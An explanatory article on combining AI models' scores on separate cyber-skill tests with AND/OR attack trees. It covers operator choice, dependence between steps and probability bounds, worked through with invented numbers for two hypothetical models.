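# Combining AI cyber sub-capability scores with AND/OR attack trees

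## What is an attack tree, and how can AI test results be placed on it?

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps and shows how those steps combine. Some steps are alternatives, where any one is enough, while others must all succeed. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s to find weak points in computer systems, buildings and business processes. AI evaluators, who measure a model's skill at separate cyber tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or moving between machines inside a network, can use a tree to combine those results into an estimate of whether the model could carry out a whole attack. Different rules for combining the results can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

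### The parts of a tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of an attacker who wants to open a safe. The goal is the root, at the top of the diagram, and the level below it shows four ways to achieve it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange beforehand for a faulty installation. The root is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Learning the combination breaks down into finding it written down and getting it from the owner, and one way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop. Eavesdropping is an AND node because all its children must succeed: the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination. A step with no children is a leaf.

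Schneier then gave each leaf a value, which in his simplest version is "possible" or "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node is possible only if all its children are. With his illustrative values, the only possible attacks were cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Computing each node's value from its children's values, from the leaves up to the root, is called propagation. Leaves can also have costs or probabilities, which require different arithmetic.

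A route is a set of leaves that reaches the root if all of them succeed, but not if any one is left out. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, call this a minimal attack. In their example, a thief who wants a PIN code can either steal a notebook or intercept transactions and defeat their weak encryption. Stealing the notebook is one route, and the two technical steps together are another. Stealing the notebook and also completing one or both technical steps would succeed, but that set is not a route because it includes an unnecessary step. Routes in the same tree can have different numbers of leaves.

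Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also call a diagram a "tree" when one of its nodes has several parents. In their pickpocket example, walking next to the victim is necessary for theft by skill and for theft by luck. A leaf with more than one parent is called a shared leaf. Shared leaves matter for AI evaluation because one skill, such as reconnaissance, can be used at several points in an attack.

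### From fault trees to attack trees

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which engineers use to work out how a machine or a plant could fail. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes a deductive procedure in which the analyst starts from an undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards through the combinations of hardware failures, human errors and software errors that could produce it. A Boeing publication on aircraft design credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with the idea in 1962 and reports that Boeing later applied it to the Minuteman missile. Ericson (1999), in slides on the history of the technique, traces it to 1961 and to H. Watson of Bell Labs, who worked with A. Mearns.

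Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the moon and returning them safely. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted the approach sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a handbook on fault trees in 1981.

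*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than 30 related techniques, credits Weiss (1991), who drew "threat logic trees", and Amoroso (1994) with bringing the method from safety to security. It finds the name "attack trees" first in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998), which Schneier co-wrote, and notes that later writers often credit Schneier alone. Schneier's patent gives him a somewhat better claim than this suggests. *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, which he filed in December 1996, defines an attack tree with AND and OR nodes and uses the same safe as an example. The 1999 article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* made the method popular in cybersecurity.

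In the patent, Schneier treats safety analysis as security analysis in which the attacker is entropy, and says the same mechanism can be used for both. The analogy is limited at OR nodes, because an intelligent attacker can compare the alternatives and choose one, while component failure involves no such choice.

A tree for a safe or a computer system also needs a description of the attacker. Schneier asks the analyst to consider the attacker's skill, access, money and aversion to risk. For example, organised criminals may accept expense and prison, while bored graduate students usually will not resort to bribery or blackmail. In AI evaluation, the attacker is the model, alone or with a human partner. The number on a leaf, called the leaf value, is then the probability that the model completes that step under the given conditions.

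Finding good leaf values has long been a weak point of the method. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) calls it perhaps the most difficult part of the process. In his example, an imaginary attack on an uncrewed aircraft, Bryant prefers historical and design data, then simple statistical models built from expert surveys, and resorts to direct expert judgement for six values. AI evaluators can give a model the same task many times and count its successes, which provides a kind of data that Bryant largely lacked.

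### Why evaluators test skills separately

A sub-capability score is a model's result on a test of one cyber skill, and much of the evidence about AI and cyberattacks comes in this form. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) observe that cyber safety evaluations typically measure specific skills. Their examples include knowledge tests and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a solver proves success by retrieving hidden text.

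This is partly for convenience. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade and that evaluators have had little access to open, reproducible networks of many machines for testing longer attacks. Evaluators also learn more about a failure from separate tests. If they score only the whole attack, a model that fails at the first step gets the same result as one that fails at the last. Liu and colleagues therefore want evaluations to show which parts of the work a system can and cannot do.

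Rodriguez and colleagues have another reason, which concerns defenders. They aim their tests at bottlenecks, the stages that present an attacker with significant hurdles, because a model that makes a hard stage much easier could change who is able to attack at all. On an attack tree, "bottleneck" has the narrower meaning of the required step whose low value limits the value of the root.

None of this gives end-to-end feasibility, the chance that a model, alone or with stated help, completes the whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also notes that these tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines and network segments. A model that succeeds on 73% of the individual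 tasks could therefore succeed much less often on a chain of them.

The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 running in the coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the tasks on breaking in through web applications and 31.7% of the tasks on spreading through a network from a first foothold. Calculating from these figures how often the system would do both against one target requires an assumption about how success at the first stage relates to success at the second. The systems they tested also set off honeypots, which are decoys that expose intruders, so a system that is good at spreading through a network may still be bad at hiding there.

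Combining scores matters in practice because of capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold may concern a whole attack while the evidence consists of scores on single skills, and someone then has to decide how to combine the scores.

### What a list of capabilities looks like

Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber skills of AI models, describes its internal taxonomy in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*. Version 1.1 (April 2025) has five top-level capabilities.

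| Capability | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Research on a target from public sources; mapping a network from inside |
| Tool and malware development | Writing software specific to cyber operations |
| Execution and tool usage | Choosing and using existing tools; working with what a system already contains |
| Operational security | Avoiding discovery; avoiding attribution afterwards |
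| Infection vectors | Finding and exploiting software flaws; social engineering |

Irregular separates a capability from a domain, the setting where someone applies the capability. Reconnaissance before an attack and reconnaissance inside the target's network have a similar goal but differ considerably in practice. The taxonomy does not specify whether they belong on a tree as one shared leaf or as two leaves with separate values, so the analyst has to decide. Irregular presents the entries under its five headings as notable examples, not a complete list. Version 1.1 added the identification of known flaws as a skill distinct from finding new flaws and from exploiting them.

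Irregular leaves planning, orchestration and the reasoning an AI agent needs for long tasks out of the taxonomy because they are not unique to cybersecurity. The company still monitors these abilities in its evaluations, since they affect many threat scenarios and weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. It leaves out general coding skill for similar reasons, adding that no clear boundary separates such background abilities from cyber skills and that some cyber tests exercise them anyway.

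This boundary is sensible for a catalogue of cyber skills, but a tree that takes its leaves only from the catalogue omits planning. An AND node counts as reached once all its children succeed, so it doesn't account for choosing the next step, carrying forward what an earlier step uncovered, or recovering when a step goes wrong. The analyst can either add a leaf for planning and find a test for it, or assume that the tests behind the other leaves already required enough planning. That assumption is easier to defend for a test that took many steps than for a short puzzle.

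### The four-leaf example

A small invented tree keeps these issues in view. Its root is a complete attack on a network:

- root = AND(entry, movement, staying undetected)
- entry = OR(software flaw, persuading a person)

Entry is an OR node with two children, so the tree has four leaves. Both children fall under Irregular's heading of infection vectors. Staying undetected corresponds to operational security, and movement from one machine to others belongs mostly to execution and tool usage. The tree has no leaf for reconnaissance, tool development or planning.

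Two invented models, A and B, have the following leaf values.

| Leaf | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Persuading a person | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Movement | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Staying undetected | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The numbers are hypothetical and are defined as success probabilities, so the 0.9 means that model A succeeds nine times in ten when it tries to get in through a software flaw. Real test scores are rarely given as success probabilities.

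The tree has two routes:

- software flaw, movement, staying undetected
- persuading a person, movement, staying undetected

Completing all four leaves also reaches the root, but this third combination is not a route because it includes both ways in and only one is needed. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that in trees with only AND and OR nodes, an extra successful step never undoes a success. In a real intrusion it could, since a second attempt at entry might alert the target. In this tree, the value for staying undetected has to account for any such effect.

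Both models average 0.5, so a ranking by average score would place them equal. But the average doesn't reflect where each score sits on the tree. A model that always fails at persuasion and always succeeds at every other leaf would average 0.75, and so would one that always fails at staying undetected and always succeeds at every other leaf. The first would complete the attack every time through the software flaw, while the second would never complete it.

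Model A's weaknesses also differ in how many routes they affect. Its 0.2 for persuasion affects only one route, which an attacker can avoid by using the software flaw, while its 0.1 for staying undetected affects both. Model B has neither comparable weaknesses nor comparable strengths. The extent to which a high value on one leaf can offset a low value on another is called compensation. How much model A's 0.9 and 0.8 can compensate for its low values depends on the operator the analyst chooses for the AND node.

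## How is a value carried from the leaves to the root?

After assigning a value to every leaf, an analyst needs two rules to calculate the root's value, one for combining the values of an OR node's children and one for combining those of an AND node's children. Schneier used such rules for his labels "possible" and "impossible".

### The bottom-up algorithm

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues write the procedure as a short program that starts at the root and calls itself on every child:

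1. At a leaf, return the leaf value.
2. At an OR node, run the program on each child and combine the results with the OR operator.
3. At an AND node, run the program on each child and combine the results with the AND operator.

Although the program starts at the root, no node gets a value before its children have theirs.

Suppose the analyst takes the maximum at OR nodes and the product at AND nodes. In the four-leaf example, entry is the only node between the leaves and the root, and the calculation has two steps:

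- Model A: entry = max(0.9, 0.2) = 0.9, and root = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072
- Model B: entry = max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, and root = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If the analyst keeps the maximum at OR nodes but takes the minimum at AND nodes, the entry values stay the same and the root values change:

- Model A: root = min(0.9, 0.8, 0.1) = 0.10
- Model B: root = min(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = 0.50

These two pairs of results measure different things. Under the product, 0.072 is the probability that model A completes the attack by its most likely single route. This holds if success at one step does not depend on success at another, and if the model commits to one way in and does not fall back on the other.

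Under the minimum rule, 0.10 is the value of the bottleneck, the weakest step on model A's best route. Every step on that route therefore succeeds at least one time in ten. The 0.10 is not an estimate of how often the model would complete all three steps in one attempt.

Both rules put model B ahead, although the two models have the same average score. Model B's root value is about 1.7 times model A's under the product rule, but five times under the minimum rule.

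### Why the two operators have to fit together

The analyst can also get the same numbers, more slowly, by listing every route, combining the leaf values along each one, and picking the best result. The table shows this for the four-leaf example.

| Route | A, product | A, minimum | B, product | B, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, movement, staying undetected | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
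| Persuading a person, movement, staying undetected | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Best route | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The bottom row matches the values from the node-by-node calculation. Published trees often have this pattern of required steps plus a choice. For example, *ATM* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) analyses a tree for gaining administrator access to the ground-station database of a small satellite. That tree also has two routes, which differ only in how the attacker gains higher privileges.

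Only some pairs of operators produce a root value that an analyst can describe as "the best route". Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) identified which pairs do in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. They define an attribute domain as a set of possible values together with two operators, ▽ for OR and △ for AND. For the most likely route, the values are the numbers from 0 to 1, ▽ is the maximum and △ is the product.

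Both operators must be associative and commutative, which means that neither the grouping nor the order of the children affects the result. Averaging two numbers at a time is not associative. If an analyst averages model A's entry and movement values and then averages the result with staying undetected, the answer is 0.475. If the analyst averages movement with staying undetected first and then averages the result with entry, the answer is 0.675.

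The further condition is that AND must distribute over OR. For any three values x, y and z:

x △ (y ▽ z) = (x △ y) ▽ (x △ z)

On the left, the attacker picks the better of two alternatives and then adds the required step x. On the right, the attacker adds x to each alternative and then picks the better combination. In the four-leaf example, movement and staying undetected together have a value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for model A, and the condition becomes:

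0.08 × max(0.9, 0.2) = max(0.08 × 0.9, 0.08 × 0.2) = 0.072

The software flaw remains the better way in after the multiplication, because both alternatives are multiplied by the same number. The OR node can therefore discard persuasion, whatever the rest of the tree contains. The same is true with the minimum, because capping two values at the same level can make them equal, as it does for model A's two routes, but can't reverse their order.

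Mauw and Oostdijk prove the general result by rewriting the tree with two rules. One merges an AND node into a parent that is also an AND node. The other splits an AND node with an OR child into separate copies, one for each alternative. Applied repeatedly, these rules turn any tree into a single OR node with a list of routes below it. The root value stays the same when nodes merge because of associativity, and when they split because of the distributive condition. The original root value therefore equals the best value over all routes. For the operators used here, this holds as long as no leaf is shared.

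Mauw and Oostdijk also give a plausible quantity that breaks the condition, the cost of defending against every attack. The defender can stop one route by blocking its cheapest step, so AND becomes the minimum. To stop all the routes, the defender adds up their costs, so OR becomes the sum. Suppose that in the four-leaf tree it costs 3 to block the software flaw, 4 to block persuasion, 5 to block movement and 6 to ensure detection.

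- Node by node, blocking entry costs 3 + 4 = 7, and the root value is min(7, 5, 6) = 5.
- Route by route, the cheapest blocks cost 3 and 4, which add up to 7.

Mauw and Oostdijk conclude from such mismatches that an analyst cannot compute this quantity from the bottom up. But in this small tree, a defender would want the bottom-up answer, because spending 5 to block movement closes both routes. The other calculation includes the cost of two defences when one is enough. When the distributive condition fails, the two calculations can disagree, and the analyst has to work out which one fits the question.

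The chance that at least one route succeeds also does not fit the definition of an attribute domain. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that one can still calculate it node by node, using a different formula at OR nodes.

Where the condition holds, working node by node takes much less computation in large trees than listing every route. A tree with ten required stages and three alternatives at each has 59,049 routes but only 41 nodes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the node-by-node algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and connecting lines, while the number of routes can grow exponentially. The trees in AI evaluation may be small enough to list by hand, but the intermediate values still help locate where a model struggles. Model A has a value of 0.9 at entry, so its difficulty lies later in the attack.

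The algorithm returns only a value, so to recover the route, the analyst has to note which child supplied the maximum at each OR node. For model A, this leads to the software flaw whether AND nodes use the product or the minimum. The result is less informative under the minimum because both routes have a value of 0.10.

It is enough here to consider only routes, and not larger combinations of steps, because an additional required step can never raise a product of probabilities or a minimum. If model A had to complete all four leaves, the product would be 0.0144, lower than the value of either route. However, an attacker who completes extra steps may do more damage, so the most damaging combination may not be a route.

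### Costs, required skill and other quantities

The right operators depend on what the leaf values measure.

| Value at the root | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability of the likeliest route | Maximum | Product |
| Weakest step on the best route | Maximum | Minimum |
| Cheapest cost | Minimum | Sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | Minimum | Sum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | Minimum | Maximum |
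| Required attacker skill | Minimum | Maximum |
| Greatest damage by a single route | Maximum | Sum |

Most of these pairs are standard. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) lists the pairs for cost, time and probability, and Mauw and Oostdijk list those for skill and damage. Neither lists the pair for the weakest step on the best route, although it satisfies the same conditions.

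An attacker minimizing cost chooses the cheaper alternative at an OR node and pays for every child of an AND node. Suppose the software flaw costs 8 units, persuasion 3, movement 2 and staying undetected 4. Entry then costs min(8, 3) = 3, and the whole attack costs 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. Comparing the full routes gives the same minimum, since the route through the software flaw costs 14 and the one through persuasion costs 9. The distributive condition holds because adding the same amount to two costs does not change which is lower.

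The best route can depend on which quantity is compared. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, puts both times and probabilities on the leaves of the PIN-code tree, where stealing the notebook is the better route on both. It takes 1 unit of time and succeeds with probability 0.07, while the two technical steps together take 100 units and succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095.

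In the four-leaf example, Model A's most likely route uses the software flaw and has a probability of 0.072 and a cost of 14, while the cheapest route uses persuasion and has a probability of 0.016 and a cost of 9. An analyst who ran the algorithm once for each quantity and reported "a 7.2% chance at a cost of 9" would describe an attack that does not exist. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues avoid this error by carrying a set of cost and probability combinations up the tree instead of a single number. The set keeps every combination that no other combination beats on both counts.

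Required skill is the leaf value that analysts could most easily confuse with an AI model's capability. It measures how skilled an attacker must be to complete the step. At an OR node the attacker can choose the easiest child, so the operator is the minimum. At an AND node the attacker must complete every child, including the hardest, so the operator is the maximum. On a scale from 1 to 10, suppose exploiting the software flaw requires skill 8, persuasion 3, movement 5 and staying undetected 6. Entry then requires min(8, 3) = 3, and the whole attack requires max(3, 5, 6) = 6.

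This rule swaps the maximum and minimum used for capability scores because its scale runs in the opposite direction. If the analyst subtracts each skill requirement from 10, the results, 2, 7, 5 and 4, measure how easy the steps are. The capability rule then gives max(2, 7) = 7 for entry and min(7, 5, 4) = 4 for the root, which is 10 minus the required skill of 6.

The mix-up would matter because a capability score measures what the model can do, while a skill requirement measures what the step demands. Suppose an analyst entered model A's scores into attack-tree software set to calculate required skill. Entry would get min(0.9, 0.2) = 0.2 and the root would get max(0.2, 0.8, 0.1) = 0.8, while model B would stay at 0.5. Model A would now appear the stronger attacker, and its poor score for staying undetected would not affect the result.

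Whether an attack needs special equipment is a yes-or-no version of required skill. An AND node needs it if any child does, while an OR node needs it only if every child does. The rule for whether an attack is possible is the reverse, so an AND node is possible only if every child is, and an OR node is possible if any child is. Mauw and Oostdijk print both rules with the operators for AND and OR nodes swapped, apparently by mistake.

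### Steps that must happen in order

An ordinary AND node does not specify the order in which its children must succeed. Many attacks have a fixed order. For example, an attacker must get into a network before moving through it. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) adds an ordered AND node, which the attacker reaches only by completing its children in a given sequence. The analyst then chooses three operators instead of two, but the bottom-up algorithm is otherwise unchanged.

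Their example calculates the shortest time an attacker needs to take control of a file server. The first route has three steps that the attacker must complete in order, taking 3, 5 and 7 units of time, for a total of 15. The second has two steps that the attacker can carry out in parallel, taking 8 and 9 units, so the route takes as long as the slower step, which is 9. The shortest time is therefore min(15, 9) = 9. If the analyst overlooked the order and treated the first route's steps as parallel too, that route would appear to take 7 units, and the calculation would return the wrong time and the wrong route.

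Order changes the result here because the ordered node uses a sum where the ordinary one uses a maximum. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that order makes no difference to required skill or greatest damage. It also makes no difference to the product or the minimum in the four-leaf example, since 0.9 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.9. Order can still affect the leaf values. The value for movement should describe a model that has already got in, because it would attempt that step only then.

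Staying undetected is harder to place in a sequence. Under the strict definition in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021), the attacker must finish every step under one child of an ordered node before starting any step under the next. Staying undetected lasts for the whole attack, so it cannot come before or after movement in this sense. An analyst who wants to show the order could put entry and movement under an ordered AND node and join that node to staying undetected with an ordinary one:

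- root = AND(ordered AND(entry, movement), staying undetected)

If both kinds of AND node use the same operator, the root values are still 0.072 and 0.125 with the product, and 0.10 and 0.50 with the minimum.

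## Which operators are right for required steps and for alternatives?

The product and the minimum gave different root values for the same leaf values. For required steps, the right operator depends on whether success at one step makes success at the others more likely. For alternatives, the right operator also depends on how many the attacker can try and how the attacker chooses among them.

### Required steps and the chain rule

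The probability that several steps all succeed is the product of each step's probability given success in the earlier ones:

P(all three) = P(entry) × P(movement, given entry) × P(staying undetected, given entry and movement)

This is the chain rule of conditional probabilities, and it holds whether or not the steps are independent. Suppose a model attacks 100 networks, gets into 60, moves through 30 of those 60, and stays undetected in 6 of those 30. The rule gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is 6 attacks out of 100.

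Separate skill tests do not usually supply these conditional rates. To test movement on its own, an evaluator places the model inside every network, including those it could not have entered. This gives a success rate over all the networks, but the chain rule needs the rate over only the networks the model would have entered. An analyst who multiplies the separate rates treats these two rates as equal. This assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the probability of success at another.

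Suppose model B gets into 50 of 100 networks, and also moves through 50 of the same 100 when the evaluator supplies access. Both test scores are 0.5, but the two groups of 50 could have 40, 25 or 10 networks in common, and model B would complete both steps only in those. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, which is right only if the groups share 25 networks.

Analysts of attack trees often assume independence anyway. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) calls the assumption standard. Bryant multiplies probabilities at AND nodes in his aircraft example, where an attacker who has to control a device and then send a false navigation message succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045. The same question about independence arises in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which gives each required tactic its own probability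 of success.

Engineers have long seen the independence assumption fail. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, lists the belief that analysts may ignore dependence among the harmful myths of risk analysis. One reason it gives is that a common cause, such as a fire, a flood or a manufacturing fault, can disable several components at once. The risk to the whole system can then reduce to the risk of that one event.

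Attacks can have common causes too. A neglected network may have both an exposed flaw and weak controls inside. Suppose half of all networks are neglected, and model B succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 in those networks and 0.1 in the rest. Its average for each step is still 0.5. Even if the steps are independent within each kind of network, the probability of completing a three-step route is:

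0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

This is almost three times the 0.125 from multiplying the averages. An evaluator who can tell the two kinds of network apart can avoid the error by calculating a root value for each kind and averaging those, instead of averaging the leaf values.

Dependence can also be negative. When a model works fast and carelessly, it may get into more networks but also set off more alarms. It would then get caught more often on the attempts where it gets in, and the product would overstate its chance of completing the attack.

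### When the minimum is exact

The minimum is the exact answer when a single factor decides every step. Suppose the model has one level of ability, X, throughout each attempt, and X varies from attempt to attempt. Each step has a fixed difficulty, and it succeeds if X is at least that high. The whole route then succeeds if X reaches the difficulty of the hardest step. Since the hardest step is also the one with the lowest success probability:

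P(all steps) = P(X ≥ highest difficulty) = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If we rank 100 attempts by model A from highest ability to lowest, the model exploits the software flaw in the top 90, succeeds at movement in the top 80 and stays undetected in the top 10. Only the top 10 attempts succeed at all three steps, so the model completes the attack 10 times in 100. Success at the hardest step guarantees success at the others, a relationship Ferson and colleagues call perfect dependence.

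The same ranking gives the maximum for alternatives. Persuasion works in the best 20 attempts, but the software flaw already works in all of those, so trying persuasion as well leaves entry at 0.9.

This argument requires some variation between attempts. If the ability and the difficulties never changed, every step would always succeed or always fail, so all the leaf values would be 0 or 1, and the product and the minimum would be equal. The two differ only when luck, the quality of a run or the hardness of the target varies, and the minimum is exact only when that variation affects all the steps together.

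Using the minimum at an AND node depends on whether one model's successes at different steps fall on the same attempts and the same targets. Evaluators may find that models with high scores on one cyber skill tend to have high scores on others, but this correlation across models is weak evidence for using the minimum.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between independence and perfect dependence. For two steps with probabilities a and b, Ferson and colleagues give a formula that covers the range:

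P(both) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here r is the correlation between the two steps when the analyst records each success as 1 and each failure as 0. For any two of model B's leaves, the formula reduces to 0.25 + 0.25r. An evaluator who runs both tests on the same networks can estimate r. When model B completes both steps in 40 of 100 networks, r is 0.6.

The analyst cannot choose r freely between −1 and 1. Ferson and colleagues show that for events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, an r of −1 would give a probability of −0.124 that both occur. For model A's entry and movement, r cannot exceed about 0.67, because the two steps cannot both succeed more than 80% of the time.

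With three or more steps, even the correct correlation for every pair is not enough to determine the probability that all the steps succeed. For example, if three steps each have a probability of 0.5 and every pair is independent, the probability that all three succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

### Bounds without any assumption about dependence

If the analyst knows nothing about how the steps are related, the leaf values still limit the result. The limits are the Fréchet bounds:

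- AND node: from max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) to min(p₁, …, pₙ)
- OR node, if the attacker tries every alternative: from max(p₁, …, pₙ) to min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The upper bound for AND holds because a route cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step. The lower bound is the route's success rate when failures overlap as little as possible. Model A fails at entry in 10% of attempts, at movement in 20% and at staying undetected in 90%. These rates add up to 120%, so every attempt could contain at least one failure, and the lower bound is 0.

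Ferson and colleagues credit Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that these are the narrowest possible bounds when nothing is known about dependence. George Boole knew at least the bounds for AND in 1854.

For model A, the AND node lies between 0 and 0.10. For model B, entry lies between 0.50 and 1.00, because its two ways in could succeed on exactly the same attempts or on entirely different ones. The analyst then has to pass a range up the tree instead of a single number. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024), in *How hard can it be?*, show how to do this for uncertain leaf values by running the calculation once with all the lowest values and once with all the highest. This works because raising a leaf value never lowers the root. The Fréchet bounds have the same property, and put model B's root between 0 and 0.50.

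These ranges overlap, so the leaf values alone are not enough to show that model B is ahead. For example, model A could complete 8 attacks in 100 while model B completed 3. But if success at one step never makes a later step less likely, the lower bound for AND rises to the product of the leaf values, by the chain rule. Model A's range becomes 0.072 to 0.10 and model B's becomes 0.125 to 0.50. The ranges no longer overlap, so model B is ahead however strong the positive dependence is.

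The choice between the product and the minimum matters less when every step is nearly certain. With three steps at 0.95, the Fréchet bounds are 0.85 and 0.95, and the product is 0.86. With ten such steps, the bounds widen to 0.50 and 0.95, and the product falls to 0.60. The choice therefore matters more for long attacks, even when a model does well on every separate test.

### Three readings of an OR node

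An OR node does not specify whether the attacker picks the best alternative, tries them all, or picks one without knowing which is best. The table shows the result for entry in each case, along with the root value calculated by multiplying at the AND node.

| Attacker's behaviour | OR operator | Entry, A | Entry, B | Root, A | Root, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best alternative | Maximum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
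| Tries them all | One minus the product of the failure rates | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.0736 | 0.1875 |
| Picks one without knowing which is best | Weighted average, here with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.125 |

To pick the best alternative, an attacker must know how likely each one is to succeed. Nicoletti and colleagues describe an omniscient attacker who knows the tree and every probability on it, and they present the result as a worst case for the defender. In the four-leaf example, model A would have to correctly predict that it is much better at exploiting software than at persuading people.

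An attacker who tries every alternative fails only if all of them fail. If the alternatives are independent, model A fails at both ways in with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so its value for entry is 0.92. Persuasion adds little because it matters only in the one attempt in ten where exploiting the software flaw fails. Model B gains much more from a second option, because its first choice fails half the time and the second then works half the time.

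Budde and Stoelinga give the general formula for two alternatives, which is the sum of their probabilities, x and y, minus the probability that both succeed. The formula holds however the two alternatives depend on each other. An analyst who assumes they are independent replaces the last term with the product xy, which gives x + y − xy. This equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), but Ferson and colleagues recommend the second version when the inputs are ranges. Suppose each of model B's ways in has a value between 0.4 and 0.6. Putting the ranges into x + y − xy term by term gives 0.44 to 1.04, which includes impossible probabilities. The second version gives the correct range, 0.64 to 0.84.

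The weighted average describes an attacker who commits to one way in without knowing which is better. Each weight is the probability of choosing that alternative. With equal weights, model A tries persuasion half the time, and its root value is almost 40% lower than if it always chose the software flaw. Model B's root value stays the same because its two options are equally good. If model A chose the software flaw 80% of the time, its value for entry would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

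Records of past attacks provide evidence about such weights. Nicoletti and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, to calculate how often attackers used each technique for a given purpose. They use these frequencies as approximate probabilities on the leaves, but warn that the catalogue does not record how often a technique succeeds. The frequencies fit more naturally as weights at a node where the attacker picks one option. An AI model might choose differently from the people in the records, so an evaluator would do better to observe which options the model chooses when free to decide.

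### Retries, budgets and detection

Yager, whose work Kordy and colleagues summarise, considered both an attacker who keeps trying options until one works and an attacker who picks the option most likely to succeed. He thought that in most situations an attacker could not realistically try everything. Whether an AI model can do so depends on the step. A model may be able to repeat work on its own copy of a program many times with little effort, but a failed attempt to persuade an employee may put that person on guard.

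Repeated attempts at a single step belong in its leaf value, not in the OR node. If model B's 0.5 for the software flaw already accounts for several tries, adding those tries at the OR node would count them twice.

Model A's probability of 0.0736 is for one attack in which the model can fall back on persuasion. If it instead launched two separate attacks, one by each route, it would get two chances at movement and at staying undetected. If those attacks were independent, its probability of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.072)(1 − 0.016) = 0.087. For model B, the probability would be 0.234, compared with 0.1875 for a single attack with a fallback. An analyst who combines the routes this way is therefore estimating the result of two attacks.

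A limited budget can rule out the fallback. In the basic setting of *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, the attacker pays in advance for every chosen step, whether or not it succeeds. With the earlier costs for the four-leaf tree (8 for the software flaw, 3 for persuasion, 2 for movement and 4 for staying undetected), the best affordable attack changes with the budget as follows.

| Budget | Ways in that the attacker can afford | Root, A | Root, B |
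|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Persuasion only | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 14 | Either one, but not both | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| 17 | Both | 0.0736 | 0.1875 |

With a budget below 14, even the maximum overstates model A's chances, because model A can't afford its best way in. The paper also mentions an extension in which the attacker tries steps one by one and reallocates the budget after each result. Model B would then save money by trying persuasion first and paying for the software flaw only if persuasion failed. Its expected spending on entry would fall from 11 units to 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, and the value would still be 0.75.

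Information about a particular target can be as useful as extra attempts. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) studies attackers whose later choices can depend on earlier events. In one example, the attacker needs to disable one of two components. Attacking a component costs 10 and disables it only if it has also failed accidentally, which has a probability of 0.5. An attacker who sees the failures before choosing succeeds with probability 0.75 and never spends more than 10. Without this information, the attacker would have to attack both components, at a cost of 20, to reach the same probability.

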